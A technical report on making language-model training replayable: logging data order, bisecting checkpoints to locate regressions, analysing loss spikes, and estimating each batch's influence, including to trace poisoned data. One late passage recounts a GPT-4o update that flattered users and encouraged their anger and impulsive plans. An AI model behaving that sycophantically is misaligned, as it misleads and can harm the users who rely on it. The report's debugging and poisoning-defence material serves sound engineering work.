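Other loaders can jump straight to a step. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* describes a loader that computes the record for step k from only the seed, the shard and k. The loader saves no position because the step number in the model's checkpoint is enough. MosaicML's loader is also designed to resume in the middle of a pass. According to MosaicML's *Source code for streaming.base.dataset*, it saves the pass, the position within it, the shuffle seed and a reference number of machines.

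Levanter, a framework for training language models, is meant to produce the same batches in the same order on a cluster of any size, and to let engineers jump around the dataset. According to its *Data Loader Design* documentation, the developers believe that jumping is impossible if the program draws sources at random and never repeats an example, because the position within each source depends on all the earlier draws. Levanter therefore takes a fixed number of examples from each source in every batch. It shuffles with a formula that converts any position into the matching example, without storing or working through the whole shuffled list.

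A rule gives the order that training should have followed, which may differ from the order it did follow. According to OLMo-core's *data.data_loader*, the manual for the loader used to train recent OLMo models, engineers who use the loader on its own and forget to call its reshuffle or reset function between passes will get the wrong data order. Someone might also edit a dataset file after training. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), a study of how models memorize text, used the Pythia models, whose data order is published, but left out the 2.8-billion-parameter version because its checkpoints might not match that order.

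### A log written during training

Abdullah X's system writes down the data as training uses it. It first draws up a complete plan, listing the examples, random seed and learning rate for every microbatch. During training, it adds one 32-byte record to a log for each microbatch:

| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Tag computed from the example identifiers | 8 | Checks the record against a separate list |
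| Random seed | 8 | Repeats the random draws |
| Learning rate | 4 | Sets exactly the same value in a replay |
| Step number | 4 | Links the microbatch to a weight update |
| Microbatch length | 2 | Checks the microbatch's size |
| Flags | 2 | Mark the last microbatch before an update |
| Checksum | 4 | Detects damage to the record |

When X trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model, each microbatch held one example and 16 microbatches made a batch. Sixteen consecutive records therefore have the same step number, and the flag on the last one triggers the weight update.

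The 8-byte tag can show that a list of identifiers is wrong, but nobody can recover the identifiers from it. X's system keeps them in a separate file, in the order training used them. To find which examples were in step t, an engineer needs this file and the step numbers. The system records the seeds, learning rates and flags for replay.

Before relying on the log, the program checks the length and checksum of each record, compares the tags with the list of identifiers, and checks hashes of both files. These checks catch accidental damage but can't catch an operator who replaces both a file and its hash, so outsiders need other evidence that a log is true. The identifiers are useful only if the examples they refer to stay the same, so X's system also hashes the prepared dataset.

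X measured the log and the list of identifiers together, and compared them with one checkpoint:

| Model | Examples used | Records | Log and list | One checkpoint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 20,256 | 5,064 | 1.3 MB | 649 MB | 0.200% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 20,256 | 20,256 | 4.1 MB | 11.1 GB | 0.037% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20,000 | 2,500 | 1.0 MB | 4.9 GB | 0.019% |

Most of the space, between 84% and 92%, goes to the list of identifiers.

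These percentages would not hold for a long training run, because the log grows with each example the model sees while the checkpoint size depends only on the model, and X's runs were short. The smallest model's log took 64 bytes per example. At that rate, a log of the roughly 98 million windows in Open-1B's run would take about 6 GB, nearly 40% of one 16 GB checkpoint. The log would still be small compared with the total size of the roughly 800 checkpoints that Gensyn saved.

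A log of what the program read can also include data the model never learned from. Open-1B's software skips five weight updates whenever the gradient is far too large. This happened twice, so the program read ten batches that never changed the weights. A log should mark such steps, or an engineer may investigate data that had no effect.

X also raises a privacy problem. If an identifier contains a person's name, keeping it in the log may conflict with a promise to delete that person's data, even after the text itself is deleted. He suggests replacing such identifiers with coded ones.

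### Looking up a step without exact arithmetic

A record of the data is useful even if nobody can reproduce the arithmetic, because looking up a batch doesn't require running the model. The best-known example is Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained in 2023 so that others could study how such models learn. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) used Pythia partly because all its models were trained on the data in exactly the same public order. Training took about 143,000 steps, each with 1,024 sequences of 2,049 tokens, and a researcher can find the text used in any step.

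The non-profit institute Ai2 published data-order files for its first OLMo models, along with a tool that shows the exact tokens in a given batch. For the newer OLMo 2 models, Ai2's *OLMo* repository links to lists of the training data and to checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. Recording only the step number may not be enough, however. Ai2 trained the last stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model three times, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights, so a document could have entered the finished model at three different steps.

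A record of which documents entered each step can help explain a strange training curve. Between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens, Open-1B's average training error rose from 2.56 to 2.66, which looks like a regression, but its error on a fixed set of test text fell from 2.65 to 2.61. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in the mix of text from batch to batch. Anyone with the data order can check this by counting how much text each source supplied to each batch.

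Looking up which steps used a document is useful when engineers suspect the data first. If they learn that someone tampered with a website, they can list every step that used its pages. Checkpoints saved before the first of those steps can't have been affected by those pages, whether or not the run was deterministic.

No document appears twice in Open-1B's training, but Donaghy's team did not remove near-duplicates shared by its two web collections. A search for a page's identifier in one collection would miss a near-duplicate in the other, so engineers also need to search the text.

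Packing also affects which data enters each step. *PolyPythias* (2025), which repeated the training of the smaller Pythia models with different seeds, refers to "batch composition" instead of "data order". The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so a new seed also changes which documents share a sequence. This grouping can also change within one run. The version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data went through its dataset about one and a half times, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* notes that the second pass contains the same documents but not necessarily the same sequences. To trace a document through both passes, an engineer needs a record of where it lies in each sequence.

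### Why a log cannot single out an example

Even a perfect record can trace a problem only to a batch. In the main phase of Open-1B, a batch contains 1,152 windows, about as much text as 3,500 average documents. Comparing the weights before and after the step can't show which window was responsible, because many different sets of gradients could add up to the same total. X's log lists individual microbatches, but this doesn't help by itself because the program doesn't keep a separate gradient for each one.

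The windows in a batch also affect one another. Open-1B's software shrinks the whole batch's gradient when it is too large, which happened at 343 steps. One abnormal window can therefore weaken the effect of the other 1,151. Inside a window, the model can use text from an earlier document to predict the next one, so a document's gradient depends partly on which documents come before it. Separating these contributions requires new computation, such as rerunning the step without some windows.

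An engineer who knows only that a behaviour appeared between two checkpoints has much more data to search. Pythia's checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, which means searching 1,024,000 sequences, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The main phase of Open-1B has a checkpoint every 100 steps, so the engineer would have 115,200 windows to examine.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so a seed and a list of files can't determine the batches in advance. Engineers have to store the data as the run produces it, and they need to store more than the text.

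A record starts with the prompts and the model's answers. AReaL, a reinforcement-learning system from inclusionAI, stores several answers with each prompt, and the example in its code is a batch of two prompts with three answers each. Engineers need to keep each prompt's answers together because many training methods compare them.

The rewards, the scores given to the answers, matter because the same answer can have opposite effects depending on its score. Suppose three answers to a mathematics question score 1, 0 and 0. A common method subtracts the group's average, 1/3, from each score. Training then makes the first answer more likely, with a strength of 2/3, and the other two less likely, each with a strength of 1/3. If a faulty scoring program gives all three answers a 1, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If it gives the 1 to a wrong answer, training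 makes that answer more likely. An engineer looking only at the text would see the same prompt and answers in every case, and might blame the data for a fault in the scoring program. The record should therefore also include the scoring program's version.

The version of the model that wrote each answer matters too. Developers often generate answers on separate machines while training continues, so an answer may come from weights that are several updates old. Many methods correct for this with the ratio

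(probability of the answer under the current model) / (probability under the model that wrote it)

An engineer can't recompute this ratio without knowing which model generated the answer. Storing the original probabilities as well is safer, since the generating and training software may compute them differently.

With deterministic generation, engineers could in principle store only the prompts, seeds and model versions, and regenerate the answers later. Regenerating them would be much slower than reading them from storage. It would also fail if the model had used a live website or another outside service, because the same request might later get a different response. The record needs to include these outside responses too, since they are another way for an attacker's text to reach the model.

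## Finding the training step where a regression began

An engineer who finds a fault in a finished model often does not know which training data to suspect. The engineer can narrow the search by testing each saved checkpoint for the fault. With exact replay and a record of the data, the engineer can then narrow it to a single step and its batch.

### Searching by halves

The usual method is bisection, which programmers also use to find the change that introduced a bug. It needs a yes-or-no test that works on any version of the model, such as whether the model gives harmful answers to more than 5% of a fixed set of prompts. The engineer tracks two training steps: L, the latest known to lack the fault, and H, the earliest known to have it.

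1. Test the checkpoint halfway between L and H.
2. If the fault is absent, move L to that step. If it is present, move H there.
3. Repeat until no saved checkpoint lies between L and H.
4. Replay training from L to the halfway point, test the result, and continue in the same way until H is the step right after L.

The fault then first appeared with the update at step H, and the data record gives the batch.

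A checkpoint every 100 steps divides Open-1B's 80,957 training steps into 810 intervals. Ten tests are enough to find the interval where a fault entered, because ten halvings can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. The interval contains at most 100 steps, so finding the exact step takes up to seven more tests (2⁷ = 128). If a fault entered at step 52,341, the first three tests would be at steps 40,500 (absent), 60,700 (present) and 50,600 (absent). The tenth test would narrow the search to the interval from 52,300 to 52,400, and six more tests, on replayed states, would identify step 52,341.

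An engineer who always starts from the latest clean state replays at most 50 steps, then 25, then 12 and so on, for a total of at most 99. Donaghy and colleagues report a median of 28 seconds per step for the main phase, so replaying 99 steps would take about 46 minutes on the original cluster. The engineer only has to store the latest clean state and the one under test.

Testing may take longer than replaying if each test involves thousands of prompts. In that case it can be quicker to test nine evenly spaced checkpoints at once, which cuts the interval to a tenth. Three such rounds would find the right interval in Open-1B, using 27 tests instead of ten.

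Few developers publish checkpoints this densely. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open language models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. The institute released 68 checkpoints of the largest, which has 375 billion parameters and trained on about 17 trillion tokens before its final tuning. An outsider could find the two consecutive checkpoints between which a regression began in about seven tests, but they would be an average of 250 billion tokens apart.

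### When bisection gives the wrong step

Bisection relies on a fault persisting once it appears. If the fault later disappears, the search still ends at a single step, but its output doesn't show that the step is meaningless.

A gradual fault has no single step where it begins. If a model's test score falls steadily from 80% to 70% over 10,000 steps, a pass mark of 78% puts the start of the fault at step 2,000, while a pass mark of 72% puts it at step 8,000. Donaghy's team met such a fault while developing Open-1B, when the gradient began to rise slowly after about 116 billion tokens. A bug in the 8-bit attention code was setting some gradients to zero, and another parameter kept growing to compensate. Bisection would have returned whichever step first crossed the chosen limit, and the batch at that step would have had nothing to do with the fault. Plotting the score at a few dozen checkpoints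 first helps show whether bisection is suitable. It works well for a sudden drop, but a long decline suggests a cause that many batches share.

One wrong result from a noisy test early on sends the search into the wrong half of the run. If each test is right 95% of the time, all 17 are right only 42% of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises this to 88%, and five times to 98%. The repeats have to use fresh prompts, or they may produce the same error.

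A fault can also come and go. If it is present from step 20,000 to 30,000 and again from step 60,000, the first test, at step 40,500, does not detect it. The search then moves to the later half and misses the earlier episode, which may contain the cause.

Faults are hardest to trace when they appear long after their cause. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied what they call time-bomb spikes, in which training looks healthy for most of a run and then fails permanently. They trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens at several learning rates. Two of these models had nearly the same error for most of training, then the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse.

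Chen and colleagues traced the failure to rounding. A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the differences between scores matter, so in exact arithmetic, adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. AdamW lets the average score drift this way. But the 16-bit format BF16 can represent only every fourth whole number between 512 and 1,024. Scores of 1 and 0 make the first token about 2.7 times as likely as the second. If both scores drift up by 800, the computer stores 801 and 800 as the same number, and the two tokens become equally likely. When they used 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer, training stayed stable for as long as they ran it.

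A search based on training error would end at the step where the error started rising, long after the drift began. A better test would measure an earlier symptom, such as the rounding error in the scores, which grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. It is unclear how common such failures are in large runs. The models in these experiments had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the researchers used unusually high learning rates to provoke the failures.

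### Telling data faults from hardware and software faults

Even when bisection finds the right step, the batch is only one suspect. A chip may have miscalculated at that moment, or the code may have a bug. An exact replay of the same steps with the same data helps to tell these apart:

| Result of the replay | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Same bits, and the fault returns | Data, code or settings |
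| Different bits, and the fault is gone | A hardware error in the original run, or an input missing from the record |
| Different bits, but the fault returns | An error in one of the runs, but probably not the cause of the fault |

The replay should run on other machines, because a permanently damaged chip may make the same mistake twice.

Gensyn hashed each GPU's data, weights, optimizer averages and gradients at every step of Open-1B. An engineer can compare the hashes of a replay with the originals to find the first step that differs, without testing the model's behaviour. Bisection finds this step reliably because two training states that differ almost never become identical again.

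Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs in which silent corruption and other numerical failures caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. All 37 came from seven servers. They were among the hardest interruptions to trace, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Engineers identified the server that held them and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

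Meta now also uses deterministic training to look for such servers. Each server runs the same small training job by itself, with the same data at every step. To make the job repeatable, the engineers turn off FlashAttention's optimizations, force NVIDIA's library of neural network operations to use deterministic methods, and disable the timing tests that the library uses to choose a method. After a fixed number of steps, every healthy server should have the same checkpoint, so one with a different checkpoint is suspect. This tests the hardware and does not replay the original run. It can miss a server that fails only occasionally, unless the engineers repeat it.

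Exact replay of the original run may get harder as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. To keep training through failures, they divide the cluster into groups, each with a full copy of the model, and let the healthy groups continue while a failed one restarts. The amount of data in a step then depends on which groups were working. To replay such a run, an engineer would need a record of which groups contributed to every step, as well as the planned order of the data. Salpekar's team checked that the final model was about as good as one from an uninterrupted run, which is a much looser standard than bit-for-bit identity.

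Replay can't separate data faults from software bugs, because it repeats both. To tell them apart, engineers keep the data fixed and change one part of the software at a time. In another early version of Open-1B, the gradient in the first part of the network grew to more than 1,000 after about 2,000 steps. Donaghy's team changed the attention code, the order of addition, the data loader and the learning rate in turn, but the problem remained. It disappeared when they replaced the 8-bit layers with 16-bit ones, so the cause had to be in the 8-bit arithmetic. The data sampler was deterministic, and they could rule it out too.

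*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find bugs in training software. The system found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that the run continued without an error message and the training error fell as usual. At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that had passed the system's checks for stable training. A normal fall in training error is therefore weak evidence that the software is correct.

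In one of these bugs, the optimizer did not restore its count of completed steps when a job resumed from a checkpoint. The training error then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Every replay starts by loading a checkpoint, so with this bug a fault could vanish in the replay and look like a hardware error. Wen and colleagues check for this by comparing the state right after loading with the state right after saving, bit for bit. ByteDance's debugging system OpGuard applies the same idea within a single step, comparing a faulty run with a similar one to find the first operation whose output differs.

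### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden, sharp rise in training error. It's the easiest regression to notice, and developers often blame the data that came just before it.

The classic case is Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model from 2022. According to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, the PaLM team saw roughly 20 loss spikes. Each time, the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The spike did not return, which suggests that the data was bad.

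In another experiment, however, the PaLM team trained on the batches surrounding a spike from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike occurred (Chowdhery et al., 2022). They concluded that a spike requires both particular batches and a particular model state. The comparison is more convincing because they describe the run as bitwise reproducible from any checkpoint.

| Starting state | Batches | Result |
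|---|---|---|
| Just before the spike | Original | Spike |
| Just before the spike | Original ones skipped | No spike |
| An earlier checkpoint | The same ones that preceded the spike | No spike |

The three tests together leave two equally reasonable explanations. Either the batches caused the regression, or the model was in a fragile state and those batches happened to come next. An engineer who ran only the first two tests would conclude that the batches were the cause.

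Some kinds of text seem to set off spikes more readily than others. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) reports that batches with spikes often contained long runs of repeated text. After the OLMo 2 team removed documents in which a span of 1 to 13 tokens was repeated 32 or more times in a row, spikes became less frequent but did not stop.

Much of the fragility comes from the optimizer. AdamW divides each update by the square root of its running average of squared gradients. If gradients stay very small, this average shrinks, and the same gradient produces a larger update. At a common setting, the average keeps 99.9% of its value at each step, so the divisor can fall by half in about 1,400 steps. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) tracked this average in a model with about 10 million parameters. The average shrank at nearly this rate before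 each of seven spikes, and giving recent gradients more weight in it reduced the spikes. *COPUS* describes a similar effect when engineers increase the batch size and learning rate partway through a run, because the average still reflects the old gradients. A planned change like this can therefore cause a spike right afterward without any bad data.

If the state is largely the cause, skipping a batch should only delay the problem. Chen and colleagues found this with short-lived spikes in small models. When they skipped the triggering batches and restored the earlier optimizer state, more spikes came later. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest error hid the spikes but made the model learn less well. Changing the network's normalization layers while keeping the same data and seeds greatly reduced the spikes in all five pairs of runs. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration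 in Chemical Space* (2025) similarly reports that spikes in models trained on molecules could not be traced to any particular training example, and that changing the network and the optimizer stabilized training.

Not every spike does lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained models on a mixture of text and biological data, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found about the same error on held-out data. The developers suspect that occasional batches with unusually large gradients caused the spikes, but they did not test this by removing any of those batches.

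Many developers now intervene only when a spike lasts. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the predecessor of K2-Horizon, flags a spike when the error rises above its recent level by much more than its usual variation. The team returned to an earlier checkpoint only for wide spikes that did not recover. Most spikes in that run came in the first 40% of training, although a severe one occurred around step 464,000.

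When a team goes back to a checkpoint and resumes training, two batches can have the same step number, one on the abandoned branch and one on the branch that led to the finished model. The log therefore has to record which branch each batch belongs to. *K2-V2* reports that its fatal spikes were on branches the team later abandoned. *K2-Horizon* describes two pairs of models that trained on identical batches, and comparing the models in each pair is an easy way to check whether the data played a role. If both models spike at the same step, the batch is more likely to be the cause than if only one does.

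Open-1B's training run skips five updates whenever the gradient exceeds 5, whether or not the data was bad. Donaghy and colleagues suggest that the run's isolated large gradients came from odd batches, such as ones with very repetitive text. They could test this with little compute by repeating the PaLM experiment. An engineer could reproduce the large gradient at step 43,737 by replaying 37 steps from the checkpoint at step 43,700, then train on the same batch from other checkpoints. If the gradient were very large from all of them, the text would be the likely cause.

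### Testing a suspected batch

When bisection and the checks above leave one batch as the main suspect, the engineer can test it directly with a counterfactual replay that omits it. If the fault disappears, that isn't enough to show that the batch caused it. Any removal changes every later step, and Speck and Shepard's experiment showed how far even one altered row can move the final weights, so a fragile fault might disappear whichever batch the engineer left out.

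The engineer therefore needs a control, which means also replaying the run without other batches of the same size. A full test has four parts:

1. Replay the steps with nothing removed and check that the bits match the original.
2. Replay them without the suspected batch and measure the fault.
3. Replay them many times, each time without a different, randomly chosen batch from nearby steps.
4. Compare the effect of removing the suspect with the effects of the random removals.

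For example, suppose the original model gives an unwanted answer to 12% of test prompts, and leaving out the suspected batch reduces this to 3%. If 19 random removals give results between 10% and 14%, the suspect stands out. If it were no different from the others, it would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. In general, if k of n random removals reduce the fault at least as much as removing the suspect does, the corresponding probability is

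(k + 1)/(n + 1)

If the 19 random removals instead give anything from 2% to 13%, the drop to 3% is no evidence against the batch.

With exact replay, each removal needs only one run. The control batches should resemble the suspected batch. If the suspected batch is mostly code, removing batches of ordinary web pages doesn't show how training on less code affects the model.

Replaying 100 steps may be enough to show whether the batch set off a fault that appeared at once. For Open-1B, the 21 replays in this test would take about 16 hours on the original cluster. Showing whether the finished model would have lacked the fault requires replaying to the end of training. From step 52,341, that would take about ten days for each run, or about seven months for all 21 if they ran one after another.

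A fault can persist after a batch is removed even if that batch contains enough bad data to cause it. If a second batch also contains enough, the fault disappears only when both are removed. This matters especially for poisoning, because an attacker may spread the same material over many batches. If removing a single batch does eliminate the fault, that batch may still be harmful only in combination with a particular state of the model, as in the PaLM spikes. Moving the batch to another point in the run helps test this. If the fault moves with it, the evidence that the data is responsible is much stronger.

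The same method works inside a batch. Open-1B's main batches contain 1,152 windows of text, so if a single window caused the fault, up to 11 further halvings would find it. The random controls can then come from the same batch, which removes any difference in timing. Halving can fail if several windows cause the fault only in combination, because neither half produces it alone. Engineers can also use gradient-based scores to choose which batches or windows to test first.

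### Regressions with no single batch to blame

Some regressions come from a choice that affects every batch. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. Three days later, OpenAI began reverting to an earlier version.

In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including new uses of user feedback and fresher data. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI initially assessed that each change had looked useful alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both looked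 good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy.

Bisection would probably have been little help here. It needed a test for sycophancy, which didn't exist, and even with one it would have found only the step where a gradual change crossed the test's threshold. If the extra reward was to blame, it acted on many batches, so leaving out any one of them would have changed little. A more useful counterfactual replay would keep the prompts and remove the extra reward. Even that might not identify the cause if the changes produced the fault only in combination. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight runs, and ten changes would take 1,024. OpenAI did not publish such a comparison, and its explanation of the cause remains tentative.

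*K2-Horizon* gives two more recent examples. Long training on extended tasks made the family's smaller models prone to repeating themselves in loops. The developers responded by adding a short round of training on pairs of answers drawn from the models' own loops, rather than looking for a batch to remove. In the smallest model, reinforcement learning on mathematics made its answers less varied, so the developers alternated between mathematics and programming.

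Bugs in data preparation can have the same effect. Wen and colleagues found one framework that left out the token marking the end of a reply when training GLM-5.3-Flash. Models trained this way do not learn when to stop. The original documents are fine, but every batch contains the fault, so replaying the run with one batch removed would not fix it. Amazon's system found most bugs of this kind before training began by comparing the prepared tokens with those that the model's official template produces.

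## Measuring how much each batch contributed to a behaviour

A counterfactual replay tests one suspected batch, but testing every batch this way would take far too long. Open-1B's training run had 80,957 batches, and leaving one out means replaying half the run on average, so the replays would take as much compute as about 40,000 complete runs. At 28 seconds per step, the original cluster would need nearly 3,000 years.

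An engineer can use calculus to estimate a batch's contribution with much less computation than retraining without it. They calculate how the finished model would change if the batch counted very slightly less, then scale up that effect to estimate the result of removing the batch entirely. One backward pass through the recorded run gives this estimate for every batch and every example in it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) showed that such estimates can closely match the results of actual retraining in small training runs.

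### Why the run has to be repeatable

Data attribution predicts the behaviour of a model that nobody has trained. Let f be some measurement of that model, such as its error on a test question, and let f̂ be the prediction. If training is random, f varies from one retraining to the next. Ilyas and Engstrom split the average squared error of the prediction into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

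Here E means the average over many retrainings. The first part, the reducible error, is the distance between the prediction and the average result, and a better method can shrink it to zero. The second part, the irreducible error, is the spread of the retrained models around their average. No attribution method can reduce it, because the models differ even though they were trained on identical data.

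In the three-step example, suppose chance shifts every result by 3, up or down with equal probability. Without the poisoned batch, the model ends at 3.75 or −2.25, which average 0.75. A perfect method would predict 0.75 and still have an average squared error of 9.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second part by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. The same data then always produce the same model, so f never differs from its average. Attribution in this setting, which they call single-model attribution, predicts how one particular model would have behaved without a given example. An engineer tracing a fault in that model needs this prediction, whereas ordinary attribution predicts how a newly trained model would behave on average without the example. Averaging single-model predictions over many random seeds gives the ordinary kind, but the prediction for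 one model cannot be recovered from the average.

Fixing the seeds still leaves small differences in arithmetic. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as a separate source of error, which made up a small part of the total for a small image classifier. They can matter much more in a long pretraining run. When Chang's team repeated one with the same seed, the resulting models behaved almost as differently as models trained with different seeds. In a run like that, the irreducible error would return unless the arithmetic was also reproduced exactly.

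### The influence function

To calculate the effect of each example, give example i a multiplier wᵢ that scales its contribution to the gradient. A multiplier of 1 means ordinary training, and 0 means leaving the example out. The influence of the example is the rate at which the measurement f changes with its multiplier, starting from ordinary training:

βᵢ = ∂f/∂wᵢ, with every multiplier equal to 1

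The estimated result of removing a set of examples R is then

f(without R) ≈ f(original) − (the sum of βᵢ over all examples in R)

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) credits the idea to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics. For simple models such as linear regression, a formula gives nearly perfect estimates of the influence. Neural networks have no such formula, because changing one multiplier changes every later step of training.

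MAGIC instead calculates the influence step by step, from the end of the run to the beginning. It keeps track of a quantity, Δ, which is how much the final measurement would change if the training state at that point changed slightly. To find the influence of a step's examples, it multiplies Δ by the effect they had on the state. It then updates Δ to account for that step and moves to the one before.

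In the three-step example, suppose the measurement is the model's final value, 3.125. Δ starts at 1 because any change to the finished model changes the measurement by the same amount. It halves with each step back because each training step halves any difference between two runs.

| Step | Batch | Update during training | Δ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clean | (1 − 5.25)/2 = −2.125 | 1 | −2.125 |
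| 2 | Poisoned | (10 − 0.5)/2 = 4.75 | 0.5 | 2.375 |
| 1 | Clean | (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The poisoned batch has an influence of 2.375, which is exactly the damage that remained at the end of the run. Subtracting it from 3.125 gives the correct value, 0.75, without replaying the run with the batch left out.

Influences are less reliable when added together. Removing both the second and third batches should leave the model at 0.5, but adding their influences gives an estimate of 3.125 − 2.375 + 2.125 = 2.875. The third batch had a large influence only because it was undoing the damage from the second. Without the poison, it would have moved the model by just 0.25 in the opposite direction.

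The estimate can also fail for a single batch if the measurement is curved. Suppose the engineer measures the squared distance between the model and the clean target of 1. This is about 4.5 for the original model, and the influence of the poisoned batch is about 10.1, so the estimate after removal is −5.6. A squared distance can't be negative, and the true value is 0.06. The estimate follows a straight line from the original model, so it's most accurate for small changes. Removing the poisoned batch is a large change here because it's a third of all the data, whereas a single batch in a real run is a tiny fraction.

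### Recomputing the training states

The backward pass needs the training state from before each step, in reverse order. Saving every state for Open-1B would take about 1.3 million gigabytes. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) solve this with the REPLAY algorithm, which saves a few states and recomputes the rest, and works only if training is deterministic.

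For example, an eight-step run has states S₀ to S₈. During training, the program keeps only S₀ and S₄. The backward pass needs S₇ first, so the program replays three steps from S₄ and keeps S₆ and S₇. Once it has used these two, it deletes them and replays one step from S₄ to get S₅. It then handles the first half the same way, starting from S₀. Altogether it replays eight steps and never stores more than four of these states at once.

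For longer runs, REPLAY divides the steps into k segments, divides each segment into k smaller ones, and so on. For T steps, it stores roughly k·logₖ T states. Ilyas and Engstrom put the total computation at T + T log T training steps. For Open-1B, that would equal about 17 complete runs with two segments at each level. With ten segments, it would equal about six runs and require about 50 stored states. Testing each batch separately would take 40,000 runs.

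These figures count training steps but not the work of differentiating them. In Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments, one backward pass took three to five times as much compute as training the model. An engineer who already has a checkpoint every 100 steps could avoid most of the repeated replaying by handling one checkpoint at a time, starting with the latest. They would load the checkpoint, replay 100 steps while storing every state, work backward through those states, and then move to the checkpoint before. For Open-1B, this would take about 1.6 terabytes of temporary storage.

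### An older shortcut

Engineers can estimate influence more cheaply by ignoring what happens after each step. The best-known method of this kind is TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed at Google. It measures how the error on a test question changes each time training uses a particular example. If a step with learning rate η uses one example, the test error falls by about

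η × (gradient of the example's error) · (gradient of the test error)

The dot product multiplies the training example's gradient by the test question's gradient, weight by weight, and adds up the results. It is positive when the gradients point in similar directions, which means that learning the example also helps with the test question. TracIn adds up these amounts over all the steps that used the example.

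In the toy example, this approach gives the poisoned batch a score of 4.75, its effect when it arrived, instead of the 2.375 that remained after later training. For plain gradient descent, an exact calculation would also multiply the score by (1 − η × curvature) for every later step, where curvature is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move. TracIn leaves out this factor, which is always one half in the toy example.

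*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey of these methods, calls the ideal version of TracIn unrealistic because it assumes plain gradient descent with one example per batch. The practical version calculates gradients only at saved checkpoints, which may make it less accurate, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But TracIn doesn't need a deterministic run or a replay, so engineers can use it on almost any model with saved checkpoints.

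### How well the estimates match retraining

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained the model, and measured its error on a test question. They repeated this with many random subsets and compared MAGIC's predictions with the actual errors. Their measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the two. A score of 1 means that MAGIC put the subsets in exactly the right order, and guessing would score 0.

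For a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. When Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and existing methods did no better than guessing. The existing methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC, approximate the influence without going back through the run. Their predictions were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to plot them on the same chart.

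MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because its straight-line estimate has to extrapolate further. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. Its average score was 0.91 for removing 1% of the data and 0.78 for removing 5%. But when they fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter language model on short stories, the score was above 0.99 for both amounts.

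These results are impressive, but they come from removing random data, and poisoned examples aren't a random subset. An attacker may write hundreds of similar examples that work together, and adding up influences can give a badly wrong total when batches interact, as the toy example showed. The language model tests also all used short fine-tuning runs.

The method also requires a measurement that changes smoothly with the weights, so a yes-or-no test such as "does the model refuse?" won't work. The engineer can instead use the model's error in predicting a particular unwanted answer.

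Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data multipliers changes the influences only slightly. Engstrom and colleagues found that ordinary training often isn't smooth, and that REPLAY then returned infinite or useless values. Making the network wider, scaling down its final outputs and moving its normalization layers helped, with little loss of accuracy. Developers have to make these changes before training, so this approach can't help with a finished model. Another workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and calculate influences only for later steps, but this can't score the data used in those first steps.

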